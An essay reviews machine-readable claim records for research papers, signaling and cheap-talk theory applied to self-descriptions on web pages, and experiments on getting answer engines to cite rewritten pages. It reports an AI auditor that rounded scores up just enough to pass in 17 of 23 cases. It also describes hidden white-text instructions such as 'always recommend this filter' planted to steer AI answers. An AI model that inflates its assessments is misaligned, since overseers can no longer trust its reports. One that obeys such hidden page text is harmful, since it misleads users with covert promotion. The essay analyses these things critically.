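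A reader can't check a rating of "high" by rerunning an analysis. They can form an opinion about the last three fields by studying the rest of the record, and may disagree with the author. For example, the paper presents the clustering and its main model of dopamine as parts of one argument, but Mainen found that the code doesn't connect them. A reader can partly check the scope by seeing which tissue the team examined, but how far the result extends beyond that tissue is the author's judgment.

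Some labels that look like bare assertions can be checked against outside records. Another of the ten papers had a preregistered design, which normally means the researchers fixed their analysis plan before they saw the data. Mainen checked the registry's timestamps and found that the team had submitted the plan after preparing the manuscript. He found no sign of misconduct, but lowered his rating of the claim that relied on the preregistration from strong to moderate.

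Even if readers can check a field, it may be that nobody has. Mainen's project verified about 28 of its 173 claims. It was clear how to verify about 125 others, but nobody had tried yet.

Software can do some of this work. Canedo's validator confirms that each identifier in the file also appears in the paper, though it can't determine whether the claim is true. Liu and colleagues tested a more ambitious checker, an AI auditor, by planting five errors in each of 23 artifacts. It found 95 of the 115 errors. It caught every claim that cited a nonexistent experiment and every claim that they had inflated to universal scope, but only 5 of the 23 experiments that pointed to a nonexistent claim. In 17 of the 23 cases, it also rounded the overall score up just enough to pass.

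An auditor could find all of these errors by comparing parts of the artifact with each other. An author who invented an experiment and matching data would leave no such mismatch. To catch that kind of fabrication, Liu and colleagues propose a further stage in which an agent reruns the main experiments without access to the reported results, so that it can't copy them.

### Whether agents do better with the records

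Canedo's own test covered only five papers and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and he admits that this is too small to be conclusive. In one case, the agent given only the prose pieced together a plausible but nonexistent command from fragments of the text, while the agent given paper.json copied the right one from the file.

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 450 questions about 30 papers and research tasks. Agents answered 93.7% correctly from the artifacts and 72.4% from conventional material, usually a PDF and its code. Most of that gap came from extra information in the artifacts rather than their format. The team had built them partly from experts' reproduction checklists and logs of failed attempts, which the other agents never saw. A large gap was therefore expected on questions about failures, where the scores were 81.4% and 15.7%.

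The fairest comparison uses the 230 questions that an agent could answer from a published paper's PDF. On those questions, agents with the artifacts scored 96.7% and agents with the conventional material scored 89.8%. The agents with artifacts also processed about 12% less text. The advantage is real but much smaller than the headline suggests.

The same problem affects the reproduction test, where agents attempted 150 tasks from 15 papers. Agents with artifacts scored 64.4% and agents without them scored 57.4%, but the graders used the same kind of expert requirements that had gone into the artifacts.

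Liu and colleagues also asked agents to improve on existing solutions to five research problems. Agents given the history of failed attempts made a useful start sooner on all five. On one problem, the agent with the history took nine minutes to adopt an idea that the agent without it reached after more than six hours. But on two problems the agent without the history finished ahead, once by inventing a trick that the history didn't mention. An older, weaker model did better with the history on both of those problems. So such a history may help weak agents but hold back strong ones, which would make it less valuable as models improve.

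In SPRA's test, the model Llama 4 Scout answered questions using either the full text of the papers, passages found by a search, or SPRA records. Other models scored its answers from 0 to 5. For questions about single papers, answers based on the records scored 2.34, close to the 2.42 for full text and well above the 1.96 for passages.

Results were mixed when the model had to synthesize five papers. The records scored higher than the passages on correctness, 3.11 to 2.96, but lower on keeping the qualifications attached to each claim, 2.53 to 2.86. The full text scored 3.73 on qualifications, higher than both. This counts against structured claims, since preserving a claim's limits is one of their main purposes. On narrower questions about how one paper relates to another, the records did keep qualifications better than the passages.

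The reduction in tokens is much clearer. Over 3,070 tasks with several papers, the model processed an average of about 66,000 tokens per task with the full text, 4,300 with passages and 3,100 with records. Records are therefore an efficient way to find and compare papers. For a synthesis in which the caveats matter, the full text still seems worth the extra tokens.

### Who should write the record

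Authors know which settings they used, what they tried first, and which command produced each figure. If the paper leaves these details out, a model that reads only the paper can't recover them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits any artifact they build from a PDF. They would rather have software record the work as it happens, from the conversations between researchers and their coding agents.

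A third party can cover papers whose authors will never fill in a form. SPRA has over a million records and needed no help from authors. It also applies the same categories to every paper, whereas "high confidence" may mean different things to different authors.

The two also have different incentives. One commenter on OpenEval was wary of reviewing papers claim by claim, because authors shape their claims to please editors. The list of things a paper doesn't claim has a similar weakness, since the author chooses what goes on it. Few authors would likely volunteer that they had registered their plan after writing the manuscript, but Mainen had no reason to leave it out.

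But third parties make errors, many of which an author would spot immediately. On his first pass through that same paper, Mainen couldn't tell whether one claim rested on a reported analysis or was only an inference from the discussion, because the web page had been cut off during the download. The complete file showed that the paper reported the analysis in full. In a separate eLife trial, software matched reviewers' comments to the claims they were about, and the reviewers judged about 80% of the matches accurate.

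The Transmitter published a proposal for machine-readable summaries that authors verify, and Mainen wants his ten papers' authors to correct his records. Having a third party draft the record and the author correct it seems better than relying on either alone, provided the record shows who wrote what. Liu and colleagues already label which entries came from a researcher and which were suggested by an AI. If an author changes "moderate" to "high", a later reader should be able to see both ratings and who gave them.

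Requarth objects to the whole project because writing a paper forces scientists to notice gaps in their reasoning, and he doesn't think the advocates of machine-readable science have dealt with the risk of losing this. His argument is stronger against having an agent write the paper than against attaching a record to it. Filling in the scope field might even expose a gap if the author does it personally. But an author who lets a model fill in the record, write the paper and answer the reviewers may never have to work out what the result means.

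## The case for discounting what a page says about itself

Anyone can type "Confidence: high" or "independently tested", whether or not it is true. The argument for giving such statements little weight is older than language models. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, and the people who built search engines learned the same lesson in practice.

### How a label loses its value

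A label is evidence for a claim only if pages with true claims carry it more often than pages with false ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

likelihood ratio = Pr(label | sound page) / Pr(label | unsound page)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "independently tested" appears on 80% of sound pages and 20% of unsound ones. The phrase is then 4 times as common on sound pages, so a reader who sees it updates their belief by multiplying their starting odds by 4. Even odds (a probability of 0.5) become 4 to 1 (a probability of 0.80).

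Without the label, a page from a firm whose filter doesn't work gets a belief of only 0.20, because most unlabeled pages are unsound. The firm can raise that to 0.80 by adding two words, so many such firms will. Honest firms that had left the label off will add it too, since their pages look suspicious without it.

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Sound pages with the label | 80% | 95% |
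| Unsound pages with the label | 20% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.06 |
| Belief in a page with the label | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Belief in a page without it | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Readers now learn almost nothing from the label, but people will keep copying it because a page still does better with it (0.51) than without it (0.33).

The words on the page are the same in both columns. What changed is who uses them, so nobody can work out a label's ratio by studying the label. A model that learned from older text and still treats the ratio as 4 would put 0.80 on pages of which barely half are sound. (Whether models really respond to credentials this way is a question for experiments.)

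Adding more labels doesn't help much either. Ten labels with a ratio of 1.06 each would raise belief to about 0.63 if they were separate pieces of evidence. But a firm that copies one label from a competitor can copy all ten, so the ten may provide little more evidence than one.

### Signs that are expensive to fake

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines when an employer can learn anything from an applicant's education. In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Reaching education level y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a threshold y\* and 1 to everyone else.

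A less productive applicant who studies up to the threshold y\* ends up with 2 − y\*. If y\* is above 1, that is less than the 1 they would get without studying. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. So a sign has to be more expensive for those who lack the quality it signals. A badge that any filter firm can buy for $500 separates only firms that will spend $500 from firms that won't. A laboratory test does better, because a good filter passes it for the ordinary fee, while the maker of a bad one has to forge the report or bribe someone.

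Spence assumes that employers eventually learn how productive their workers are and correct their beliefs. An answer engine may never receive evidence of whether a filter removed any lead, so its mistakes can last much longer. Spence also assumes that applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Many web publishers post for years, so their reputations can help make their claims credible, as signaling costs do in his model.

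This leaves room for an obvious reply to the case for discounting, which is that some of what a page says about itself is hard to fake or easy to check:

- **Signed provenance:** a digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed this exact text. If the laboratory signs its report, the filter firm can't alter the removal rate without breaking the signature. The signature doesn't show that the laboratory measured correctly.
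- **A dated archive copy:** if a public archive saved the page in March, the firm can't have written it in November. This matters most for predictions and analysis plans, such as the late preregistration that Mainen caught from a registry's timestamps.
- **Open data:** anyone can rerun the analysis. A cheat has to invent data that survive this, which takes more work than typing "high confidence", though AI is making it easier.

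The reply is correct. In each of these cases, the evidence is the signature, the archive or the data, and the page's own statement only points the reader to it. The argument therefore applies only to statements that nobody can check.

Even infrequent checks can deter false labels. If a false label brings a firm $1,000 in extra sales and exposure would cost it $50,000 in lost business, the lie loses money on average when the chance of exposure is more than 2%. But a site that somebody set up last week and will abandon next month has almost nothing to lose, so the same label deserves more weight from an old firm than from a new one.

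When readers can check every statement, they can also learn from what a writer leaves out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a family of models, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose every filter firm has a laboratory report it could publish for free. The firm with the best result publishes. Readers then think less of the firms that haven't, so the next best publishes too, and so on until only the worst firm has no reason to publish. This reasoning fails if some firms are silent because they couldn't afford the test.

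### When free talk is informative

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled an informed sender and a receiver who has to act on the sender's report. The receiver knows that their interests differ somewhat, and allows for it.

In a common version, given in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the truth is a number θ. The receiver wants the action to equal θ, and the sender wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. For the filter firm, let θ be the share of lead its filter removes, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and let the action be the reader's estimate of that share.

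Suppose b is 0.1, so the firm wants readers to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the true one. If readers believed any number it gave, the firm would report 0.6 when the true figure was 0.5. Readers would learn to subtract 0.1, the firm would learn to add more, and exact numbers would stop being informative.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the firm reports only "low" or "high", with the boundary at x. Readers who hear "low" estimate the middle of the lower range, x/2, and readers who hear "high" estimate (1 + x)/2. A firm exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, which means that its preferred estimate, x + b, lies halfway between them:

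x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3. Readers can trust the firm to tell them whether its filter removes more than 30% of the lead, but not to be more precise than that. With b at 0.25 or more, the boundary disappears and the firm's words carry no information. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium of their model, messages only identify which range the truth falls in. Under further assumptions, they showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' interests become more similar.

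Even this is generous to the filter firm, because the model assumes the sender wants to exaggerate only modestly. A real firm may want the sale no matter how much lead its filter removes. The MIT notes cover senders whose preferences don't depend on the truth. In any equilibrium, such a sender must be indifferent among all the messages it uses. If the firm always prefers a higher estimate, every message it uses must lead to the same estimate, so readers learn nothing. The model leaves out later checks and lost reputations, which are the main reasons to believe a firm.

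Talk is sometimes worth believing even when anyone could say the same thing. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two assumptions that economists make at different times: that talk is never credible, and that it generally leads to good outcomes. A model should normally believe a software company that labels a manual "for version 3", or a shop that lists its opening hours, because neither gains anything by misleading its customers.

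Statements against the author's interest also deserve belief. Google's spam policies allow paid links if the site marks them in its code with rel="sponsored" or rel="nofollow". Marking a link this way gives up the ranking credit it would otherwise pass on. Few sites would mark an unpaid link as sponsored, so that label is strong evidence that a link is paid, even though any site can add it. A missing label is much weaker evidence that a link is unpaid, because sites that hide their sponsors leave it out too.

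### What happened to the keywords tag

Web authors have described their pages to machines before, using the keywords tag, a line in a page's code that lists what the page is about and that visitors don't see. Google (2009) explained that about a decade earlier, search engines judged pages only by their own content, and authors soon stuffed the tag with irrelevant words. By 2009, Google had therefore ignored the tag for years.

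In the announcement's example, Alice finds that her competitor Bob has put her company's name in his keywords tag. Google told her not to worry, because the tag had no effect on its web ranking. But Google also sold a search appliance for use inside organizations, which could still match such tags. Google didn't explain the difference, but the cheap talk model would predict it, since employees labeling documents for their colleagues have little reason to cheat. Google also sometimes displayed a page's own description under its search result without using it to rank the page. An answer engine could likewise display an author's summary without using it to rank the page.

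The writer Cory Doctorow had made the general case eight years earlier in *Metacrap* (2001), which attacked the hope that everyone would describe their goods and documents in reliable machine-readable form. The first of his seven obstacles was "People lie", but some of the others apply even to honest authors. For example, when Nielsen asked families to log what they watched on television, they reported watching more *Masterpiece Theater* and *Sesame Street* than set-top boxes later recorded. Makers of washing machines would also disagree about the categories themselves, because each wants the list to begin with whatever its own machines do best.

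Structured claims have the same problem. A scientist who honestly overrates her own result will enter "high" in the confidence field, and penalties for lying won't change that.

Doctorow thought metadata was useful if treated skeptically, but he preferred what he called observational metadata, which people create while doing something else. His main example was Google's use of links. Authors usually link to a page because it is useful, so counting links reveals what other people think of it.

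Links were harder to fake than keywords, but once they affected ranking, people began to trade them. Google's current spam policies forbid paying for links to raise a ranking, sending someone a free product in return for a review with a link, and using programs to create links. They also cover sites that rent out their reputation, such as a medical site that hosts an advertiser's page about casinos. Judging a page by what others say about it, instead of by its own claims, therefore makes faking harder but not impossible.

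### Google's advice on AI search

In the "mythbusting" part of a guide announced on May 15, 2026, Google (2026) advises that sites don't need special files, markup or rewriting for AI. According to the guide, rewriting is unnecessary because Google's systems understand synonyms, and pages don't need to be broken into small pieces because the systems can find the relevant part of a long page. According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, a note added in June clarified that an llms.txt file neither helps nor hurts a site in Google Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that the company has compared the file to the keywords tag.

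The comparison between llms.txt and the keywords tag is only partly fair. Both are self-descriptions that visitors rarely see, and an author could fill either with nonsense. But authors abused the keywords tag because it affected rankings, and Common Crawl found very little manipulation in llms.txt files. A coding agent that uses llms.txt to find the right page of a manual is also like the employee with the search appliance, because in both cases the author wants the search to succeed.

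On the day it published the guide, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the clarification added no new rules. The existing rules ban text that an author hides from visitors to manipulate search engines, so they seem to cover instructions like the ones Ethan Mollick hid on his book's website. The guide warns that creating a separate page for every variation of a query, mainly to influence rankings or AI answers, is also spam.

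All of this applies only to Google's own products, and Google has an interest in the advice. Its ranking is easier to defend if fewer sites try to influence it, and a shop that can't improve its position by rewriting a page has more reason to buy an ad from Google. Google's guide also directs shops to Merchant Center and Business Profiles, which are Google services for listing products and businesses.

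Google's guide calls for the same caution as any other self-description. Google has little to gain from falsely denying that it uses llms.txt. Its advice on rewriting pages is less convincing, because Google would want to discourage rewriting even if it worked. Google also says only that sites don't need to rewrite their pages, which doesn't mean that rewriting would have no effect.

Google does use some of what sites assert. In July 2026 it expanded its instructions for marking up product categories and sale dates. These are the seller's own statements, but a customer who clicks can often see whether a sale price is real. Google has stopped displaying markup for lists of questions and answers and for fact-checks (ClaimReview) in search results. Abuse was the problem with the keywords tag, but Google gave no sign that it was behind either of these decisions. Its stated reason for dropping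 ClaimReview was to simplify the results page.

### Hidden commercial influence

A shopper can recognize an ad when a search engine labels it "Sponsored". Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that generative engine optimization (GEO) removes this protection. A company can place favorable material in reviews, forums and reference pages, and the answer engine then presents it as evidence. In their example, a user asks ChatGPT for the best office chair without knowing that a chair company has hired a GEO firm to influence the answer.

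They expect that if readers and engines give more weight to neutral-looking pages than to ads, companies that hide their motives will do better than companies that admit them, and more companies will hide them. The label argument applies here too, with the appearance of neutrality as the label.

The argument is plausible, but Wen and colleagues don't measure how common such influence is. They compare search results with AI recommendations for skincare and gaming chairs and attribute the differences to GEO, although the two systems could easily differ for other reasons. In their one experiment, they found that rewording a question often changes which sites an engine cites, which shows that citations are unstable but doesn't show who paid for them.

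One proposal is for answer engines to display a notice when the evidence in an answer comes from sources with commercial ties. To avoid false alarms, the notice would rely on clear signs such as the rel="sponsored" link attribute, structured information about funding, and the tracking codes in affiliate links, which earn a site a commission on sales.

The first two come from the site itself, so the notice would appear only for companies that disclose. If it also makes users trust an answer less, it penalizes companies for disclosing and makes the original problem worse. Wen and colleagues partly anticipate this. They suggest adding that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim false, and they want engines to demote sources that hide their influence, but engines would first need a way to find those sources. The tracking code is a better sign, because a site that removes it may lose its commission.

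### Telling optimization from manipulation

Wen and colleagues don't think GEO is harmful in itself. Honest and dishonest firms both want to appear in the answer, but honest firms accept limits on how they get there. Martinez turns this distinction into four tests, and a page must pass all of them. The examples and the last column of the table are illustrations.

| Test | What it requires | How the filter firm could fail | What would reveal the failure |
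|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic preservation | The rewrite keeps the facts and qualifications true | It drops the words "for new cartridges" | The test data or the old page |
| Evidentiary authenticity | Others can verify the statistics, reviews and references | It invents a customer's review | The customer, or sales records |
| Content–instruction separation | The page informs users and gives the model no hidden commands | It hides "always recommend this filter" in white text | The page's code |
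| Disclosure and fairness | The firm admits its commercial interest and doesn't invent faults in competitors | It pays for a forum post that looks independent | Records of the payment |

The tests are a good guide for an author, who knows the answers. But an engine can usually apply only the third test from the page alone. For the others, it needs outside records or has to guess from the style of the text.

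Passing the tests, which assess only what the author did, isn't enough reason to believe a page either. If the firm did have its filter tested, "independently tested" is honest. But when nine in ten unsound pages also use the phrase, its likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so a reader learns little from it.

### The cost to honest small publishers

Martinez warns that strict screening against promotion could penalize small publishers who are just describing their products, while lax screening favors companies that can produce a lot of text. A small firm that sells filters, for example, has to describe them somewhere, and it may have no press coverage or famous customers to rely on instead.

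Ignoring a label is better than penalizing it. An engine that ignores the label treats the ratio as 1, so a page that started at 0.5 stays there, which is close to the correct 0.51 and does the firm little harm. Penalizing the label would be a mistake even on the pessimistic numbers, because 95% of sound pages carry it and only 90% of unsound ones do, so the penalty would affect honest firms slightly more often than dishonest ones.

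Ignoring labels does harm where few people have copied them yet. With the ratio still at 4, an honest page with the label should get 0.80, but an engine that ignores the label leaves it at 0.5. A blanket rule against self-description therefore discards good evidence in fields where authors have little reason to lie.

Demanding expensive proof can hurt even those who can supply it, as happens in Spence's model. Suppose half the applicants are worth 1 and half are worth 2. If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signaling, the more productive applicants earn 2 but pay y\*/2 for their education, which leaves them with between 1 and 1.5. The signal separates the two groups perfectly, but the more productive applicants are worse off than if it hadn't existed. A small firm with a good filter could end up in the same position if answer engines began to require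 certificates that cost thousands of dollars.

The firm would spend less if the engine did more of the checking. If the laboratory already publishes its results, the engine can look up the filter there at no cost to the firm. This doesn't help a firm that has never had its filter tested, but the firm can still list the filter's materials and price on its page, and a model has little reason to doubt either.

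## Does rewriting a page make answer engines cite it?

Sellers of GEO often quote a gain in visibility of "up to 40%". The figure comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that named the practice and appeared at a conference in 2024. The gain was real, but the paper defined visibility more narrowly than most buyers would assume.

### The study behind the 40%

Aggarwal and colleagues built a simple answer engine. For each question, it gave the text of Google's top five results to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations. The team then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and ran the question again with the rewritten page replacing the original.

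They tried nine rewriting strategies. Three added quotations, statistics or references to sources. Three made the text more fluent, simpler or more authoritative, and two added technical terms or unusual words. The last was keyword stuffing, the old search engine trick of repeating words from the question.

To measure how much of an answer came from each page, the team mainly used position-adjusted word count. It adds up the words in every sentence that cites the page and gives earlier sentences more weight:

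score = sum of [words in the sentence × e^(−position of the sentence / number of sentences)]

If a sentence cites two pages, they split the credit for its words. The team then rescaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100. If an answer has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page, the page cited in the first sentence gets 35 points and the page cited in the last gets about 17. The team gave earlier sentences more weight because it assumed that people read the start of an answer more closely, but it didn't test this on readers.

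The average page scored 19.3 before any rewriting, close to the 20 that five equal pages would each get. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%, which is where the slogan comes from. Statistics raised it to 25.2, better fluency to 24.7 and references to 24.6. An authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3, and keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7.

The 41% is a gain in one page's share of an answer. The page was in the model's context both before and after the rewrite, so the experiment can't show that a search would find the rewritten page more often. It also had no users, so it didn't measure clicks.

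Some of the gain may also have come from made-up facts. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to a sentence about robots in the workplace, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Martinez points out that the team didn't strictly require the added statistics and references to be true. A filter firm that copied the method carelessly could publish an invented removal rate.

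The team repeated part of the experiment on a real product, Perplexity, where added quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1. This test covered only 200 examples, and the team uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity didn't have to search for them.

Because the scores always add up to 100, one page can gain only what the other four lose. This is clearest in a run where the team rewrote all five pages at once. When they added references to every page, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% on average, and the top page lost 30.3%. Aggarwal and colleagues think this could help small sites compete with large ones. It might, but a page with a low score needs fewer points to gain a large percentage. If the top page began with 30 points and the fifth with 8 (invented numbers), those changes would take them to about 21 and 17, and the top page would still be ahead.

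### When competitors rewrite their pages too

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting a page makes a model cite it earlier in the answer. It tried nine strategies, most of them from the original study, in each of six domains: retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, only three of the 54 combinations of strategy and domain produced a statistically significant improvement, all in retail or video games. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote them, none did.

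The three successes were small. The best strategy, modeled on llms.txt, put a short Markdown summary at the top of the page. For retail products, it moved the page's citation up by 0.36 places on average. The citation rose in 26.2% of cases, fell in 12.8% and did not move in the rest. Placing an unedited page first in the context moved its citation up by 2.77 places. The engine sets that order, so an author can influence it only by ranking better in the search.

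Added statistics did well in the original study, but here they moved citations down by 0.53 places for web questions and 0.80 for debates. Both results can be right, since a page can supply more of an answer's words without appearing earlier in it. Puerto and colleagues argue that the original study's position-adjusted scores also suggest no improvement in order. The scores give little support for this, since the best strategy scored 27.8 on plain word count and 27.2 after the adjustment for position, keeping nearly all of the gain.

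Puerto and colleagues also applied a strategy to several pages in the same context. The average gain shrank steadily as more pages used it and approached zero when all of them did. This is almost inevitable with a ranking, because a page can only move up if another moves down.

In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the original strategies on the original questions with newer models. Adding quotations now raised the position-adjusted score by only 10% with one model and 12% with another. Newer models may give quotations less weight. But this team's prompts also told the rewriting model not to invent quotations, sources or numbers, which could explain part of the drop.

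The team, from the bank Capital One, then rewrote the competing pages as well. The right-hand column below averages over five levels of competition, from no rewritten competitors to all four:

| | Competitors leave their pages alone | Competitors rewrite too (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Page left alone | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Page with added quotations | 22.0 | 19.6 |

Adding quotations raises a page's score whether or not other firms do the same, so each firm has a reason to do it. But if they all do, each page scores slightly lower than it would have if nobody had rewritten anything. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it benefits the GEO consultants rather than the firms.

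Sourirajan and colleagues propose a small model to help a page stay ahead of its competitors. It reads the competing pages and picks a combination from 15 strategies. Without competition, it raised the score from 20.0 to 32.6 but lowered a faithfulness rating from 8.3 to 4.9. That rating measures how far the text departs from the original, so, as the team acknowledges, it can't distinguish invented facts from true additions. Anyone using such a tool would have to check every sentence it added.

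### Two pages that differ in one respect

A rewrite usually changes many things at once, which makes it hard to tell what worked. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, therefore built pairs of product reviews that differed in only one of 18 factors. They replaced real brands with fictional ones, gave each pair to a model as its only two search results, and recorded which page the model cited first. They ran each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position, except when they were testing position itself. They ran 252,000 trials on six models.

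They report the results as odds. Odds of 6 mean that the expected winner comes first about six times for every time it comes second, or 86% of the time. Odds of 1 mean an even split. The six models differed greatly, so the table gives the lowest and highest odds for selected factors.

| Expected winner and loser | Lowest odds | Highest odds |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first, listed second | 1,795 | over 10,000 |
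| On topic, about other products | 221 | over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026, dated 2019 | 14.4 | over 10,000 |
| States a price, states none | 6.3 | over 10,000 |
| Confident, heavily hedged | 2.7 | 754 |
| Dated 2026, no date | 1.2 | 13.0 |
| Clear sections, dense paragraphs | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Relevance and position have the most influence on whether an answer engine cites a page. Puerto and colleagues also found that position mattered far more than rewriting. Breaking the text into sections made no consistent difference, although some publicists tell authors to use as many headings as possible.

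A page dated 2026 beat one dated 2019 almost every time, but its advantage over a page with no date was much smaller and often not statistically significant. A recent date seems to help mainly when a competing page's date is visibly old. Publishers supply both dates and prices themselves, but customers can catch a false price more easily than a false date.

The preference for confident text could lead authors to drop honest qualifications, such as the filter firm's "for new cartridges". The experiment is weak evidence for doing so, because its hedging was unnaturally heavy. For example, the hedged version of a vacuum cleaner review described a product that "might possibly deliver cleaning with what could be around 30,000 Pa suction".

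The design also means the results may not carry over to real engines, which usually give the model more than two pages, and real pages have familiar names on them. GPT-4o also wrote all the reviews. The odds therefore describe what decides between near-identical texts by unknown firms, and a well-known brand might outweigh several of these factors.

### A rewritten page still has to be found

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the pages into the context themselves. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), this is still the standard way to compare GEO methods. *SAGEO Arena* instead made the rewritten page compete again for a place in the context.

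They collected 171,003 web pages and 2,700 queries. For each query, they ran the whole search and picked one of the ten pages that reached the answering model, GPT-5-mini. A language model rewrote that page without knowing the query. The team then put the new version back into the collection and repeated the search.

When the model rewrote only the body text, the page did worse at every stage. Averaged over ten strategies, its chance of appearing in the top 20 of the initial search fell by 9%, and its chance of staying in the top ten after reranking fell by 16%. GPT-5-mini cited the page for 47% of queries instead of 50%, a relative drop of 6%.

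The initial search ranked pages by the words they shared with the query, so fancier vocabulary hurt a page's ranking. One rewrite changed "sleeping" to "somnolence", a word few people search for. Polishing the grammar reduced performance in the initial search by only 1%. AutoGEO hurt pages the most, cutting retrieval by 36% and citations by 22%. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) describes AutoGEO as a system that uses learned preference rules to guide or train a rewriter. Its rewrites tended to be much longer than the original pages.

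When the team switched to a retriever that compares meanings, the average loss in the initial search was only 2%. The large engines don't publish how their retrievers work, so we don't know how much of this would happen in ChatGPT or Google. The choice of test pages also tilts the result toward losses. Every page started in the top ten after reranking, so at that stage a rewrite could move a page out of the top ten but not into it. A page that started fifteenth might have gained from the same changes.

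Rewriting only the structural fields (the title, the headings, the short description that search engines display and the schema.org markup) gave a better result. Retrieval rose by 22% and citations by 2%. The test may exaggerate the benefit, because its search gave each structural field the same weight as a passage of body text. The team also didn't separate the effect of markup from that of titles, and putting the right words in a title is ordinary search engine optimization. The result therefore may not conflict with Google's advice that sites don't need special markup. When the team asked GPT-5-mini which passages it had relied on, most of those it listed came from the body.

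They then used these findings to design a method that puts the important names and numbers in the structural fields and the main claim at the start of the body. It raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%, the best result in the study, but they tested it on the same benchmark they had used to develop it, so it needs to be tested elsewhere. The filter firm should be especially careful, because shopping was the only domain where all ten original strategies lowered the citation rate.

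### Two million citations from live products

Laboratory engines can only approximate the real ones. For *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, Moore and Dunne (2026) collected about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews over six months, and measured more than 60 features of about 10,000 cited pages. The prompts concerned 19 firms that sell software to other businesses. Moore and Dunne's company, Discovered Labs, tracks AI citations for clients.

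Moore and Dunne's most important control was to compare pages within the same website. Suppose a famous software company has FAQ blocks on 90 of its 100 pages, and each page gets 40 citations. An unknown competitor has the blocks on 10 of its 100 pages, and each page gets 4. Across both sites, pages with an FAQ block average 36.4 citations and pages without one average 7.6, though the blocks make no difference on either site. They found the same kind of distortion in real data, and it affects any study that pools pages from many sites.

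Most of the usual advice, including FAQ blocks, author biographies and page speed, had no statistically clear effect. Structured data had no clear effect either, although the team could only check it on third-party pages because their software often failed to read it on company sites. The site a page was on mattered far more, and alone accounted for 32% of the variation in citation counts.

The main factor that held up was the overlap between the words on a page and the words in the prompts. Pages with one standard deviation more overlap received about 30% more citations. This measure isn't simply circular, because Moore and Dunne also counted the prompts that never led to a citation. Pricing pages also received about a third more citations than comparable pages, which fits the effect of stated prices in the experiment with paired reviews.

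No firm in the study changed its pages at random, so the data can't show that adding customers' words to a page would raise its citations. Pages that use those words may be cited because they answer the question better. The prompts could also inflate the association, because the team's analysts drafted a set for each client and may have picked up the client's vocabulary. Consistent with this, the association was more than twice as strong for clients' own pages as for competitors'.

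The sample also includes only pages with at least two citations, so it can't show why engines ignore a page altogether, which is the usual problem for a small firm. Word overlap still mattered when the team analyzed April's citations separately, but the full model from the earlier months explained less than 2% of the variation in April. The study therefore gives authors some reason to use their customers' words, but no reliable way to predict citations.

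### Text that the model wrote itself

Many authors now ask a language model to format or rewrite their pages, and language models did most of the rewriting in these experiments. Authors would have a reason to do this if answer engines favored text rewritten by a model. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) found a strong preference, but for a very particular kind of text.

Researchers gave a model a question, such as who the best Twitch streamers are, along with real web pages, and had it write an answer and then expand that answer into an article without changing its substance. They swapped the article for one of the original pages and asked the question again. The model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, compared with 7.4% for human-written originals and 9.4% for originals that a detector classified as AI-generated.

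The model's articles also scored higher than the originals for directness and relevance in GPT-5.2's ratings. But quality explains only part of the citation gap. Among pages with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the model cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the others 13.3%. In a regression that controlled for all eight quality ratings, the model's own article still had an advantage of about 26 percentage points, while AI authorship by itself gave none.

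Druck and Smith can't tell whether the model was responding to its own style or its own conclusions. Its conclusions seem at least as likely, because the article answered the exact question the model was about to get, with the answer the model had already reached from much the same pages.

A page that an author writes and has Claude edit for headings and grammar is very different from that article. The closest comparison is the AI-generated originals, which had no advantage once the researchers controlled for quality. *SAGEO Arena* is the more useful guide for this author. In its tests, light editing did little harm, while long rewrites with new vocabulary made pages harder to find.

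*SAGEO Arena* hints that the choice of rewriting model matters. When three models rewrote the same pages, GPT-5-mini's versions won 73.2% of the comparisons at the answering stage. The team attributes this to their having more substance than Llama's versions, which were short and full of keywords. But GPT-5-mini also wrote the answers, so it may partly have favored its own work.

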